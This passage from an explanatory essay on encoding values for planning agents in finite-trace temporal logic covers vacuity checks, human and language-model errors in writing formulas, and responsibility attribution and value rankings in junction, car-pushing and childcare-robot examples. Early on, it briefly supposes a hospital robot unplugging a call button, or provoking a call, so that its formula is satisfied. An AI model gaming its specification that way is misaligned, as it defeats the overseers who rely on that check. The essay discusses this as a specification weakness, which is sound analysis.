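- F(do(1, Move) → crossed2) becomes F¬do(1, Move). This is true of every finite trace, so the check raises a warning whatever the plan is.

A vacuity warning can be harmless. At the junction, when neither vehicle has crossed at the start, 11 of the 16 joint plans satisfy G(do(2, Move) → F crossed2), and the other five end in a collision. Four of the 11 satisfy it vacuously because vehicle 2 never moves, but this isn't suspicious, since vehicle 1 cannot stop vehicle 2 from trying to move. In the hospital, the same warning appears whether the robot unplugged the call button or nobody needed to call that night. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask whether anyone would have called if the robot had left the button alone.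 The check also misses the case where one answer serves for ten calls, because that answer does affect whether the formula holds.

The formula is also awkward to repair. Adding F call would make it false on a night with no calls, and a robot could then satisfy it by provoking a call. Forbidding unplugging rules out one way of preventing calls, but the designer has to think of the others. A condition such as G buttonWorks covers more of them, but it is also false when someone else breaks the button.

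### How often people get it wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, the survey of misconceptions about LTL, participants translated between short English sentences and formulas, mostly about a panel with three coloured lights. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, later tested students who had taken lectures on LTLf, attendees of a symposium on finite-trace logics, and newcomers to temporal logic. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

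| Participants | Writing a formula | Explaining a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, LTL | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, LTL | 47% | 24% |
| 22 students in 2023, LTL and LTLf | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students in 2024, LTL and LTLf | 25% | 16% |
| 24 symposium respondents, LTL and LTLf | 34% | 20% |
| 31 newcomers before a lecture, LTL | 66% | 48% |
| 24 newcomers after a lecture, LTL | 63% | 39% |

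Every group in the table found writing formulas harder than explaining them. Judging whether a given trace satisfies a given formula was easier still. The three groups tested on finite traces got between 2% and 8% of those questions wrong. The table doesn't show that the specialists were worse than the students, because the groups answered different sets of questions and some symposium attendees were short of time.

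In *Little Tricky Logic*, the most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", such as writing G(x → y) instead of G(x → Gy). When explaining formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud confused "until" with its weak version. At the junction, the choice between the two would determine whether vehicle 1 violates its duty when nobody crosses.

The finite-trace study included the sentence "Red is on exactly once". Fourteen people wrote F(red ∧ XG¬red), which rules out the light coming on again but allows it to have been on before. On a finite trace, this formula also wrongly rejects the case where the light comes on only at the last moment, because the strict "next" requires a later time point. A correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ NG¬red).

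Another question was about the meaning of G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). No finite trace with a red light satisfies this formula, because each red light requires another one two steps later and the trace eventually ends. One participant answered incorrectly that the trace needs at least three states.

People often have to approve a formula that someone else wrote, or that a program learned from data. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 people, most with little or no background in formal methods, could check such formulas. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical measurements and time limits. In each of 30 cases, participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, along with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no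 plan could meet it.

The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50% on average. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. For a safety value, this is the dangerous kind of error, because the purpose of checking is to find any bad trace that the formula allows.

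The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. The study is limited as evidence about practice because the game was new to everyone and mistakes cost participants only a small bonus. Still, Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that temporal specifications are interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

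### Translation by language models

Writing formulas can be hard, so people have built tools to automate it. Older tools such as FRET required users to phrase requirements in a restricted form of English. In 2023, nl2spec used language models to translate free text, with a person correcting the translation of individual phrases. More recent evaluations generally agree that language models write well-formed formulas, but the results are weaker on whether the formulas have the right meaning.

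*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a test on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Without worked examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated 49 of the requirements (44%) correctly. In one case it left out an "eventually" that the English only implied. In another it dropped an implication, so a rule about what to do under certain conditions became a claim that those conditions always hold.

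Newer models probably do better, though the evidence is thin. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked each of six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then graded the 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models can now be useful in practice for this task without special training. However, the sample is small, and they chose the requirements partly to cover the common patterns.

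One of their measures, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With c correct formulas among n attempts, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of five attempts are correct, pass@1 is 40% but pass@3 is 90%. The higher figure is useful only if someone can pick out the correct formula, and the capture-the-flag experiment gives little reason to count on that. Newcomb and Ochoa also measured how often a model's five attempts agreed with one another, but a model can agree with itself and be wrong every time. They had each model explain its formula in English as well. This may help a reader spot a mistake, though English text did not make Siu's participants more accurate.

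Some of the difficulty lies in choosing the atomic propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates finding the right temporal structure from *grounding*, or matching phrases to the propositions of a particular domain. In one example, "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" must become search(wine_glass). Existing systems were accurate on the structure, often above 90% in earlier papers, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they also had to ground the phrases. The paper pairs each formula with one trace that satisfies it and one that violates it, so a program can test a translation by checking whether it gives the right result on both.

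*LTLGuard* (2026) gets better results from small models by restricting their output to valid syntax and showing them similar worked examples. The models with the least knowledge of LTL improved most. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports syntactic validity above 90% across several studies, but found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks. It also notes that a verification program that checks a plan against the wrong formula can report no violation when the plan is unsafe.

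Alternatively, the user can judge traces without ever seeing a formula. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a program that learns LTLf formulas this way. In its example, the user wants a robot to pick something up and deliver it. The user accepts a trace with *pickup* at one time point and *deliver* at the next, and rejects a trace where both are true at a single time point. These two labels rule out F pickup ∧ F deliver, which is true of both traces, but F(pickup ∧ XF deliver) remains possible. The program then looks for another trace that satisfies some of the remaining formulas but not others, and asks the user to judge it.

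People seem to label traces fairly well, and their labels could expose the unplugged button if a query happened to include it. But labels can't supply a missing atom. If the traces don't record who owns a toy, the program can't learn to distinguish stealing the toy from taking it back, however many traces people label.

### Who supplies the values

Grandi and colleagues deliberately designed the model in the toy-sharing paper to work the same way whether someone imposes the values or the agent learns them, and whether the values are moral, social or practical. But they assume all agents share one value base. The hospital paper divides the work into identifying ethically sensitive situations, designing a language for values and designing algorithms that compare plans. Deciding which values the robot should have is not one of these steps.

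The values come from whoever writes the formulas and the action theory, or from whoever labels the traces if a program learns the formulas. For the childcare robot, this could be the manufacturer, the nursery or the parents, and they may well disagree about whether Adam can take his toy back. If a language model translates a sentence into a formula, it also resolves ambiguities that the sentence's writer may never have noticed. Human participants did the same in *Little Tricky Logic*, where some read "Blue will turn on" as requiring the blue light to be off at the start, while the researchers meant only F Blue. If the light is on throughout a trace, the first reading is false and the second is true, so an agent might be held responsible for a violation under the first reading only.

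## Responsibility for one outcome, after the plan and before it

Parker and colleagues judge who is responsible for an outcome, such as a collision, by comparing the joint plan the agents carried out with others they could have carried out. They define active, passive and contributive responsibility, which differ in whose plans the comparison keeps fixed.

### Whose plans stay the same

Take an outcome ω and the joint plan that the agents carried out. The starting state and the action theory never change. Then:

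- Agent i is *actively responsible* for ω if ω is true under every joint plan in which i keeps its own plan, and false under at least one joint plan of any kind. We fix i's plan and vary everyone else's.
- Agent i is *passively responsible* for ω if ω occurred, and ω is false under at least one joint plan in which everyone except i keeps their plan. We fix everyone else's plans and vary i's.
- Agent i is *contributively responsible* for ω if ω occurred and i belongs to some group J with two properties. If all members of J keep their plans, ω is true whatever the rest do. If only the members other than i keep their plans, ω is false under at least one joint plan.

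The earlier table of 16 joint plans illustrates active and passive responsibility. Each row fixes vehicle 1's plan and each column fixes vehicle 2's. Vehicle 1 is actively responsible for an outcome if it occurs in every cell of vehicle 1's row but not in every cell of the table. Vehicle 1 is passively responsible if the outcome occurred but does not occur in some other cell of the same column.

All three definitions require a joint plan under which ω is false, so nobody is responsible for something inevitable, such as the sun rising, which is Parker and colleagues' example. The plans being compared must have the same length, though. Read literally, their definition of active responsibility allows the joint plan that avoids ω to have any length, so an agent could count as avoiding the sunrise with a plan that ends before dawn.

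### Making something happen and letting it happen

Active and passive responsibility come from Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, who were interested in emotions such as guilt and pride that depend on judging who is responsible. They worked in STIT, a logic of "seeing to it that". If STIT_J ω means that the actions of group J guaranteed ω, the three notions become:

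- active: STIT_{i} ω, where ω was not inevitable
- passive: ω ∧ ¬STIT_{everyone except i} ω
- contributive: STIT_J ω ∧ ¬STIT_{J without i} ω, for some group J that includes i

The first is the "deliberative stit" that John Horty and Nuel Belnap studied in 1995. The second is perhaps the easiest way to remember passive responsibility, which means that the outcome occurred and the others had not already jointly guaranteed it.

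*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) describes active responsibility as making ω happen and passive responsibility as merely letting it happen. This is roughly right, but in the plan-based version the distinction depends only on whether the agent's plan was enough to guarantee the outcome. A vehicle can therefore be passively responsible for a crash that it drove into, or actively responsible for an outcome that it produced by sitting still. Some other accounts do tie passive responsibility to omissions. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023), for example, the passive form involves an agent allowing something that it could to some extent have prevented.

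### Verdicts at the junction

If neither vehicle has crossed and both follow "Move, Move", they collide at the first step. Vehicle 1 is passively responsible for the collision, because "Skip, Move" would have let vehicle 2 cross first and vehicle 1 cross next. It is not actively responsible, because vehicle 2 could have waited. The same reasoning applies to vehicle 2. Both vehicles are passively responsible under all five joint plans that end in a collision, and neither is ever actively responsible for one, because neither vehicle's plan can guarantee a collision by itself.

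Now suppose both vehicles skip twice. Vehicle 1 doesn't cross, and it wouldn't have crossed no matter what vehicle 2 did, so vehicle 1 is actively responsible for G¬crossed1. Vehicle 2 isn't responsible for this in any sense, because it can't make vehicle 1 cross.

The table gives these verdicts and a few others.

| Both vehicles follow | Outcome | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, Move | there is a collision | passive | passive |
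| Move, Move | vehicle 1 never crosses | passive | passive |
| Skip, Skip | vehicle 1 never crosses | active and passive | none |
| Skip, Skip | nobody crosses | passive | passive |
| Skip, Skip | at least one vehicle fails to cross | active | active |

The last three rows describe the same trace. Vehicle 2 bears no responsibility, passive responsibility or active responsibility, depending on which true formula we ask about. So whoever chooses the formula has a lot of influence over the verdict, even when nobody disputes the facts.

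The last row also shows that active responsibility does not imply passive responsibility. Each vehicle's plan alone ensures that at least one vehicle fails to cross. But if either had moved, the other would still not have crossed.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009 draft; published in *Mind* in 2012) describes a case with the same structure. Two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and sniper 2 would have fired whatever sniper 1 did. If one bullet is enough to kill, neither sniper is passively responsible, since the victim would have died anyway. If passive responsibility were the only kind, neither would be responsible for the death, but both are actively responsible.

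### Three men and a car

Neither notion works when an outcome requires several agents and more take part than necessary. In Parker and colleagues' example, three men push a car off a cliff, and it takes two to move it.

The three men pushed the car off the cliff together, yet none of them is actively or passively responsible. One man's pushing does not guarantee that the car goes over if the other two stop, so he is not actively responsible. If he had stopped, the other two would still have pushed the car over, so he is not passively responsible either.

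Contributive responsibility fixes this. For man 1, let J be men 1 and 2. If both push, the car goes over whatever man 3 does. If only man 2 is sure to push, the car may stay where it is. So man 1 is contributively responsible, and the same argument works for men 2 and 3.

Suppose instead that men 1 and 2 push while man 3 watches. Men 1 and 2 are now passively responsible as well, because either of them could have saved the car by stopping. Man 3 is not responsible in any sense. Whichever group we put him in, his standing there adds nothing to what the group guarantees. (If he could have pulled the handbrake, he would be passively responsible.)

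With only two agents, as in the junction example, contributive responsibility adds nothing to active and passive responsibility. The group J is either the agent alone, in which case the agent is actively responsible, or both agents, in which case the agent is passively responsible.

### Necessary parts of sufficient groups

Parker and colleagues adapted contributive responsibility from Braham and van Hees, who give the example of a jogger trapped by a fallen tree. It takes two people to lift the trunk, but three passers-by lift it together. Braham and van Hees want all three to count as causes of the rescue.

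The NESS test, from legal theory, counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions, all of which actually held. No single rescuer was necessary for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of some sufficient pair. Braham and van Hees translate the test into game theory by replacing conditions with players' chosen strategies. Their definition of a causal contribution has the same form as contributive responsibility.

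They also describe a case where the translation goes wrong. Assassin 1 can poison a victim in the morning, and assassin 2 can shoot him in the afternoon. Assassin 2 adopts the strategy "shoot only if he hasn't been poisoned". Assassin 1 poisons the victim, who dies, and assassin 2 never fires. But assassin 2's strategy guaranteed the death, so under the translation he counts as a cause of it.

Fixed plans avoid this problem because they contain no "only if". A plan without shooting doesn't guarantee a death. But a closely related problem remains. Suppose the poison kills at the first step and assassin 2 shoots the body at the second. His plan guarantees F dead whatever anyone else does, and there are joint plans under which the victim lives. So assassin 2 is actively responsible for F dead, even though the victim was already dead when he fired.

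A more precise formula helps. If the outcome is X dead (the victim is dead at time 1), assassin 2 is not responsible for it in any sense. But this fix requires someone to notice that F dead was too coarse. The problem is that the definitions consider what whole plans would have guaranteed and ignore how the outcome actually came about. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) supports the general idea of Braham and van Hees's approach but criticizes their game-theoretic formulation of the causal condition.

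### Somebody always contributed

Contributive responsibility has a property that the other two lack. If an outcome occurred and was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. Parker and colleagues prove this by removing agents from the full group one at a time:

1. Fix everyone's plans. Only one trace is now possible, and ω is true of it, so the full group guarantees ω.
2. Release the agents one at a time, so that each released agent may do anything.
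3. Once every agent is free, nothing guarantees ω any more, because we assumed that some joint plan avoids it.
4. So there must be a first release that breaks the guarantee. Just before it, the remaining group guaranteed ω. Without the released agent, it doesn't. That agent is contributively responsible.

In the car example, suppose we release man 1, then man 2, then man 3. After the first release, men 2 and 3 still push the car over. After the second, man 3 can't do it alone, so the proof identifies man 2. If we release the men in a different order, the proof can identify a different man, but it is always the second one we release.

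In general, an agent is contributively responsible exactly when we can release the agents in some order where its release breaks the guarantee. If agent i is contributively responsible because of group J, we can release everyone outside J first, which leaves the guarantee intact, and then release i, which breaks it.

This result bears on what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is that it can be hard to say who is responsible for an outcome when many people act together. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group is sometimes responsible for an outcome although no member is. The completeness result implies, at least in this model, that if a group causally contributes to an outcome, so does at least one of its members. The group could still be to blame when no member is, because an agent can contribute to an outcome innocently.

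The result also depends on which agents the model includes. The model has no chance events, so the agents' actions determine everything that happens. If a gust of wind helped push the car over the cliff, a designer would have to model the wind as another agent, and the wind might then be the contributively responsible one.

Adding people to the model can cause problems too. Braham and van Hees discuss a case in which someone promises to water a neighbour's plant, forgets, and the plant dies. The Queen of England didn't water it either. If the Queen is an agent in the model and has an action for watering the plant, she is passively responsible for its death. Braham and van Hees respond that choosing the game already settles whose conduct is being judged, so that choice needs a justification. I think this is right and also applies to action theories, because the promise distinguishes the forgetful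 neighbour from the Queen but appears nowhere in the effect conditions.

### What the agent knew

So far, responsibility has depended only on what the agents did and could have done. Parker and colleagues call this *causal* responsibility. They also define an *agentive* version, which requires the agent to have known that its actions would, or in some cases might, lead to the outcome.

Lorini and colleagues distinguish what an agent knows before choosing, after choosing but before learning the others' choices, and after everyone's choices are public. Parker and colleagues use the middle stage, where each agent's choice is a plan.

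An agent is *agentively actively responsible* for ω if it is actively responsible for ω and its plan guarantees ω from every starting state it considers possible. When vehicle 1 skips twice, it is agentively actively responsible for never crossing, because it knows that it will stay put whether or not vehicle 2 has already crossed.

An agent can be actively responsible for an outcome without being agentively responsible for it. Suppose vehicle 2 has already crossed, but vehicle 1 doesn't know this and drives straight on. Vehicle 1 is actively responsible for getting across, because nothing vehicle 2 does can now stop it. It is not agentively responsible, because as far as it knew, vehicle 2 might still have been waiting to cross and might have hit it.

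The knowledge condition makes no difference to passive and contributive responsibility. Both involve allowing an outcome, so Parker and colleagues require only that the agent considered the outcome possible. In their model, every agent considers the true starting state possible, along with every plan the others might follow, so any outcome that occurs meets this requirement.

### Is "possible" enough for blame?

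One objection is that almost anything is possible. Suppose vehicle 1 moves off because vehicle 2 looks parked and empty, and vehicle 2 suddenly pulls out. Vehicle 1 is passively responsible for the collision, just as it would be if it had raced vehicle 2 to the junction, though most people would judge the two cases very differently.

Parker and colleagues grant this. They say a more intuitive definition would require the outcome to be reasonably likely from the agent's point of view, but their model has no probabilities and no information about what the other agents are likely to do. They also do not claim to define moral responsibility, the kind that merits praise or blame. They believe agentive responsibility is necessary for it but not sufficient.

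Braham and van Hees do aim at moral responsibility, and they agree that a causal contribution is not enough. They also require an autonomous choice and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. In one of their examples, Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One friend is going to a Bob Dylan concert instead, and the other will go only if all three do. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend.

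Joan's choice guarantees that the three of them don't attend the wedding together, though they could all have gone. So she is actively responsible for this outcome, and also agentively responsible, since she knew it would follow from her choice. Braham and van Hees find it counterintuitive to hold her morally responsible, because her friends were never going to make the choices that would have let her prevent it.

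They solve this by counting only feasible choices by others, meaning choices that belong to some equilibrium of the game (roughly, a combination of choices that rational players might make given their preferences). The *avoidance potential* of a strategy is the number of feasible combinations of the others' choices for which an agent following that strategy is not a causal factor in the outcome. Roughly, an agent is morally responsible if they were a causal factor and could reasonably have chosen a strategy with a higher avoidance potential.

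We can try this on the junction. If neither vehicle has crossed and all four of vehicle 2's plans are feasible, then for a collision vehicle 1's plans have these avoidance potentials:

- "Skip, Skip": 4
- "Skip, Move": 3
- "Move, Move" and "Move, Skip": 2 each

Unlike passive responsibility, this distinguishes the vehicle that waited one step before crashing from the one that drove straight in. But vehicle 2's preferences would determine which plans to count, and the junction example doesn't include those preferences.

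Another approach requires more knowledge. In *An epistemic logic of blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao (2020) argue that a group is to blame for an outcome only if it knew that it had a strategy to prevent it and knew what the strategy was. The group must also be a minimal one of this kind, so it can't include people who make no difference. An earlier preprint, *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), describes the same change as going from "could have prevented" to "knew how it could have prevented".

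Naumov and Tao's games last a single round, but we can treat a whole plan as one choice. Vehicle 1 is then still to blame for a collision, because it knew that skipping twice would prevent one. It is not to blame for failing to cross, even if it never tried, because it had no plan that was certain to get it across. The two vehicles together did have such a plan, in which vehicle 1 moves at once while vehicle 2 waits a step, so the pair is to blame for vehicle 1's failure to cross. Blaming the pair seems sensible after a collision, but less so when vehicle 1 never tried to move. Active responsibility handles that case, among others, better.

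None of these definitions covers an agent that should have known more than it did. They take as given the set of starting states that vehicle 1 considers possible, so they assign the same responsibility to a vehicle with a broken camera as to one that could have looked but didn't.

### Checking a plan in advance

An agent can apply the definitions of responsibility while it is still choosing its plan. Agent i *anticipates* a given kind of responsibility for ω under its plan if i would bear that responsibility in some starting state that i considers possible, under some joint plan that contains i's plan.

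An agent counts as responsible before the plan is carried out if it would be responsible in at least one possible case. Parker and colleagues considered requiring responsibility in every possible case, but found little use for such a strong condition.

Some of the notions imply others. After the event:

- Agentive active responsibility implies active responsibility, by definition.
- Active responsibility implies contributive responsibility, with the agent alone as the group J.
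- Passive responsibility implies contributive responsibility, with everyone as the group J.

The same implications hold for anticipation. In addition, an agent that anticipates contributive responsibility also anticipates passive responsibility. Suppose i contributes to ω as a member of J. Since J without i does not guarantee ω, there is some joint plan in which the other members of J act as before and ω is false. If i returns to its original plan while the other agents' plans stay the same, all of J acts as before, so ω is true. Since i could have made ω false by acting differently, i is passively responsible in this new case.

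After all three men have pushed the car, each can truthfully say that it would have gone over without him. None of them can rely on that excuse beforehand, because only one of the others might push, and then his own push would make the difference. Anticipated contributive and anticipated passive responsibility are therefore equivalent, and an agent that avoids anticipated passive responsibility avoids every other kind.

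### A guarantee that is easy to meet

Parker and colleagues prove that, for any outcome ω, an agent has a plan under which it does not anticipate agentive active responsibility for ω. If some joint plan makes ω false from a starting state that the agent considers possible, the agent's part of that joint plan does not guarantee ω, so the agent can follow it. If there is no such joint plan, ω is unavoidable and nobody can be responsible for it.

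They suggest that this could be useful for building provably safe planning agents, since one could verify that an agent will never be actively responsible for violating a value. But passing this test gives little protection against crashes. At the junction, all four of vehicle 1's plans pass it for collisions, including driving straight in without waiting ("Move, Move"), because vehicle 2 might always stay where it is.

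The result also depends on the knowledge condition. Suppose an agent has to cut either a red wire or a blue one, and doesn't know which of them sets off a bomb. For each wire, there is a possible starting state in which cutting it guarantees an explosion and cutting the other would have avoided it. The agent therefore anticipates causal active responsibility under both plans. It would also anticipate agentive active responsibility under one of them if it knew which wire was dangerous.

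Avoiding anticipated passive responsibility is a much stricter test. If an agent has any plan that it knows will satisfy a value φ, then the plans that pass the test for ¬φ are exactly those it knows will satisfy φ. Any other plan might lead to ¬φ, and if it did, the agent would be passively responsible because it could have prevented ¬φ by choosing a plan guaranteed to satisfy φ.

### Coordinating without communication

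The main result about anticipation concerns a group of agents with a shared value φ. If some joint plan can satisfy φ, and every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for ¬φ, then φ is satisfied. This holds even if the agents don't communicate and none of them could guarantee φ alone.

The proof combines the earlier results. Suppose φ was attainable but the agents violated it. By the completeness result, some agent is contributively responsible for ¬φ. That agent must have anticipated contributive responsibility, and therefore passive responsibility, which contradicts the assumption.

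We can also show this more directly. A plan passes the test if it satisfies φ whenever any of the agent's plans would, given what the others do. Game theorists would call this a dominant plan for φ. If we start from a joint plan that satisfies φ and replace each agent's plan in turn with the dominant plan that agent actually follows, no replacement can make φ false. The joint plan the agents actually follow therefore also satisfies φ.

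The trapped jogger example illustrates the theorem. Lifting is a dominant plan for each of the three passers-by, because it frees the jogger if exactly one other person lifts and does no harm otherwise. If everyone avoids anticipated passive responsibility for leaving the jogger trapped, all three lift and the jogger gets out, although none of them could have freed the jogger alone.

Suppose instead that there is only room for two people, and a third would get in the way. Lifting is wrong if both of the others lift, and standing back is wrong if only one does. Nobody has a plan that passes the test, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though any two of them could free the jogger if they agreed who should stand back. The theorem works well when one more contribution never hurts, but it doesn't help people agree on who should hold back.

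### What it costs at the junction

The vehicles need to take turns at the junction, but only "Skip, Skip" passes vehicle 1's test for collisions. Every other plan includes a move, and vehicle 2 might make its first move at the same moment. Longer plans have the same problem, because however long vehicle 1 waits before moving, vehicle 2 might wait just as long. If vehicle 2 applies the same test, it also stays where it is.

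The theorem holds because there is no collision. Parker and colleagues point out that this also works at junctions with three or more cars. No driver can prevent the others from crashing into each other, but each can avoid responsibility by not moving. If they all do so, nobody crashes, but nobody gets through the junction.

If the shared value is instead that both vehicles end up across, neither vehicle has a plan that passes. The table shows what vehicle 1 anticipates under each of its plans.

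| Vehicle 1's plan | A collision | Vehicle 1 never crosses | At least one vehicle fails to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move, Move | passive | passive | passive |
| Move, Skip | passive | passive | passive |
| Skip, Move | passive | passive | passive |
| Skip, Skip | none | active and passive | active and passive |

Four joint plans get both vehicles across safely, but the vehicles have no way to settle on one because neither knows what the other will do. If vehicle 1 knew that vehicle 2 always sets off at the first step, "Skip, Move" would pass the test in all three columns, because vehicle 2 would cross and vehicle 1 would follow. A traffic rule can provide this kind of knowledge if drivers can count on each other to obey it. Parker and colleagues list beliefs about the others' likely actions among the extensions they hope to add, and Lorini and colleagues' original framework could already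 accommodate such knowledge.

Without it, vehicle 1 either risks passive responsibility for a collision or is certain to be actively responsible for never crossing. Most people would say a crash is worse than a wasted journey, but the definitions apply to one outcome at a time and don't rank outcomes.

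## Ranking plans when there are several values

Vehicle 1 has two values at the junction, avoiding a collision and getting across, and none of its fixed plans guarantees both. To choose a plan, it has to compare violating one value with violating the other. This is difficult partly because it doesn't know what vehicle 2 will do. Values can also clash in the simpler case where a single planner controls every agent and knows everything.

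### When no plan satisfies everything

In the hospital paper, Grandi and colleagues call a set of values a *moral conflict* if no plan of any length satisfies all of them, given the action theory and the initial state. They use the term even when the values have nothing to do with morality.

Some conflicts depend on the initial state. If Rob, the childcare robot, starts with one toy, he can't satisfy both subsistence values, which require each child to have a toy at the end. If he starts with two toys, there is no conflict.

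Other conflicts come from the action theory and arise from every initial state. Suppose a designer thinks it unfair for either vehicle to go first, and asks for both to cross at the same moment:

F(¬crossed1 ∧ ¬crossed2 ∧ X(crossed1 ∧ crossed2))

This formula is logically consistent, but no plan satisfies it because, under the rules of the junction, vehicles that set off together collide. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict.

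A logical conflict doesn't depend on the initial state or the action theory. For example, F deliver requires at least one delivery, and G(deliver → XF deliver) requires every delivery to be followed by another. A finite trace with any deliveries has a last one, so it can't satisfy both formulas, although an infinite trace could.

By this definition, there is no moral conflict at the junction. When neither vehicle has crossed at the start, seven of the 16 joint plans get vehicle 1 across without a collision. A central planner could pick one of these plans, but vehicle 1 cannot, because it chooses only its own half of the joint plan.

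One response to a conflict is to set values aside until a plan can satisfy the rest, which Grandi and colleagues call a *contraction*. Every plan produces one, namely the set of values that it satisfies, so the useful contractions are the minimal ones, which give up no value unnecessarily. With one toy there are three:

- Rob gives the toy to Adam, which satisfies Adam's subsistence value and property.
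- Rob gives the toy to Beth, which satisfies Beth's subsistence value and property.
- Rob keeps the toy, which satisfies property and equality, because both children have nothing.

Each satisfies two of the four values, so counting values doesn't decide between them either. In a starker example from Grandi and colleagues, a robot has to choose between killing someone and leaving a door open. There are again two minimal contractions, and nothing so far favours leaving the door open.

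### Priorities, by inclusion and by counting

Grandi and colleagues therefore arrange the values in a *value base* (Ω₁, …, Ωₘ), a list of sets with the most important values in Ω₁. They compare plans lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, so only the first difference between two plans counts. There are two versions of this comparison.

- *By inclusion*, we find the first level where the plans satisfy different sets of values. If one set contains the other, the plan with the larger set is better. If neither contains the other, the plans are incomparable.
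- *By counting*, we find the first level where the plans satisfy different numbers of values, and the plan with the larger number is better. If there is no such level, the plans are tied.

In the toy-sharing paper, subsistence comes first, property second and equality third. The table shows the case with one toy, assuming the children do nothing.

| Rob's plan | Subsistence (two values) | Property | Equality |
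|---|---|---|---|
| Give the toy to Adam | only Adam's satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Give the toy to Beth | only Beth's satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Keep the toy | both violated | satisfied | satisfied |

Under both versions, giving the toy to either child is better at the first level than keeping it. If we swap subsistence and equality, keeping the toy is better at the first level, because the children are equal when neither has anything.

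The two versions differ on which child should get the toy. By inclusion the plans are incomparable, because each satisfies a subsistence value that the other violates, while by counting they are tied. Suppose a fourth level contains "make no noise", and Rob can reach Beth quietly but would make noise reaching Adam. Counting then favours giving the toy to Beth, because the fourth level breaks the tie, whereas inclusion stops the comparison at the first level and leaves the plans incomparable.

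Grandi and colleagues think incomparability can be useful for representing ethical dilemmas, but a robot still has to act. Counting makes any two plans comparable, but it treats all values at the same level as interchangeable.

Both versions are sensitive to how the designer divides values into formulas. Suppose we write subsistence as one formula, "Adam and Beth each have at least one toy", instead of two. The meaning and the priorities are unchanged, but with one toy, every plan now violates the formula, so subsistence no longer distinguishes the plans. Property doesn't either, so the ranking depends on equality, which favours keeping the toy, and Rob leaves both children with nothing.

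One argument for this framework is that its decisions are easy to explain. One plan always beats another at a single level, so Rob can justify giving the toy away by naming a subsistence value that he would otherwise have violated.

### Where the robot's own goals go

The hospital robot also has desires, or goals, which Grandi and colleagues distinguish from its values. They insert the whole set of desires into the value base at level μ, which they call the robot's *degree of morality*. Values that were at level μ or below move down one place. With m levels of values, μ ranges from 1, where desires come before all values, to m + 1, where they come last.

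The robot's first value is G¬dangerous and its second is G¬annoyed. Its goal is to reach its destination, preferably without delay. The table shows whether the robot asks a person in its way to move, which makes it late, or sounds the horn, which counts as dangerous near the operating theatre.

| Degree of morality | Order of priorities | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
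| μ = 3 | safety, not annoying, desires | ask | ask |
| μ = 2 | safety, desires, not annoying | horn | ask |
| μ = 1 | desires, safety, not annoying | horn | horn |

Grandi and colleagues suggest lowering μ from 3 to 2 for an urgent delivery to an ongoing operation. They would never allow μ = 1 for this robot, because it would then sound the horn beside the theatre to save time.

The arrangement works, but "degree of morality" is an odd name for what changes in the urgent case. A robot that hurries blood to a patient during surgery isn't behaving less morally than one that waits politely. The patient's need for blood is a moral reason, so it would be more natural to list it among the values. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats an agent's own achievement as self-interest, which would always come last if the agent is to choose the most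 rational of the morally acceptable policies. That corresponds to fixing μ at m + 1 and representing urgency some other way.

### Best cases, worst cases and blame

So far each plan has led to one trace. An agent that doesn't know the others' plans has to compare sets of possible traces. In the toy-sharing paper, Grandi and colleagues define two simple ways to do this, using the counting version of the value base:

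- *Optimistic comparison* ranks plans by the best trace that could result.
- *Pessimistic comparison* ranks plans by the worst trace that could result.

We can apply both to the junction, with G¬collision and F crossed1 as the two values, each on its own level.

| Vehicle 1's plan | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Move, Move | crosses safely | collides and never crosses |
| Move, Skip | crosses safely | collides and never crosses |
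| Skip, Move | crosses safely | collides and never crosses |
| Skip, Skip | no collision, never crosses | no collision, never crosses |

A pessimistic vehicle always skips, whichever value comes first. If avoiding collisions comes first, "Skip, Skip" is the best plan at the first level. If crossing comes first, all four plans fail at the first level in the worst case, and "Skip, Skip" is the best at the second. An optimistic vehicle moves under either order and is indifferent between moving immediately and waiting a step first.

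Here the ranking of plans depends only on the attitude to uncertainty. Whether safety or progress comes first makes no difference, because the worst result of moving violates both values, so there is never a trade-off between them.

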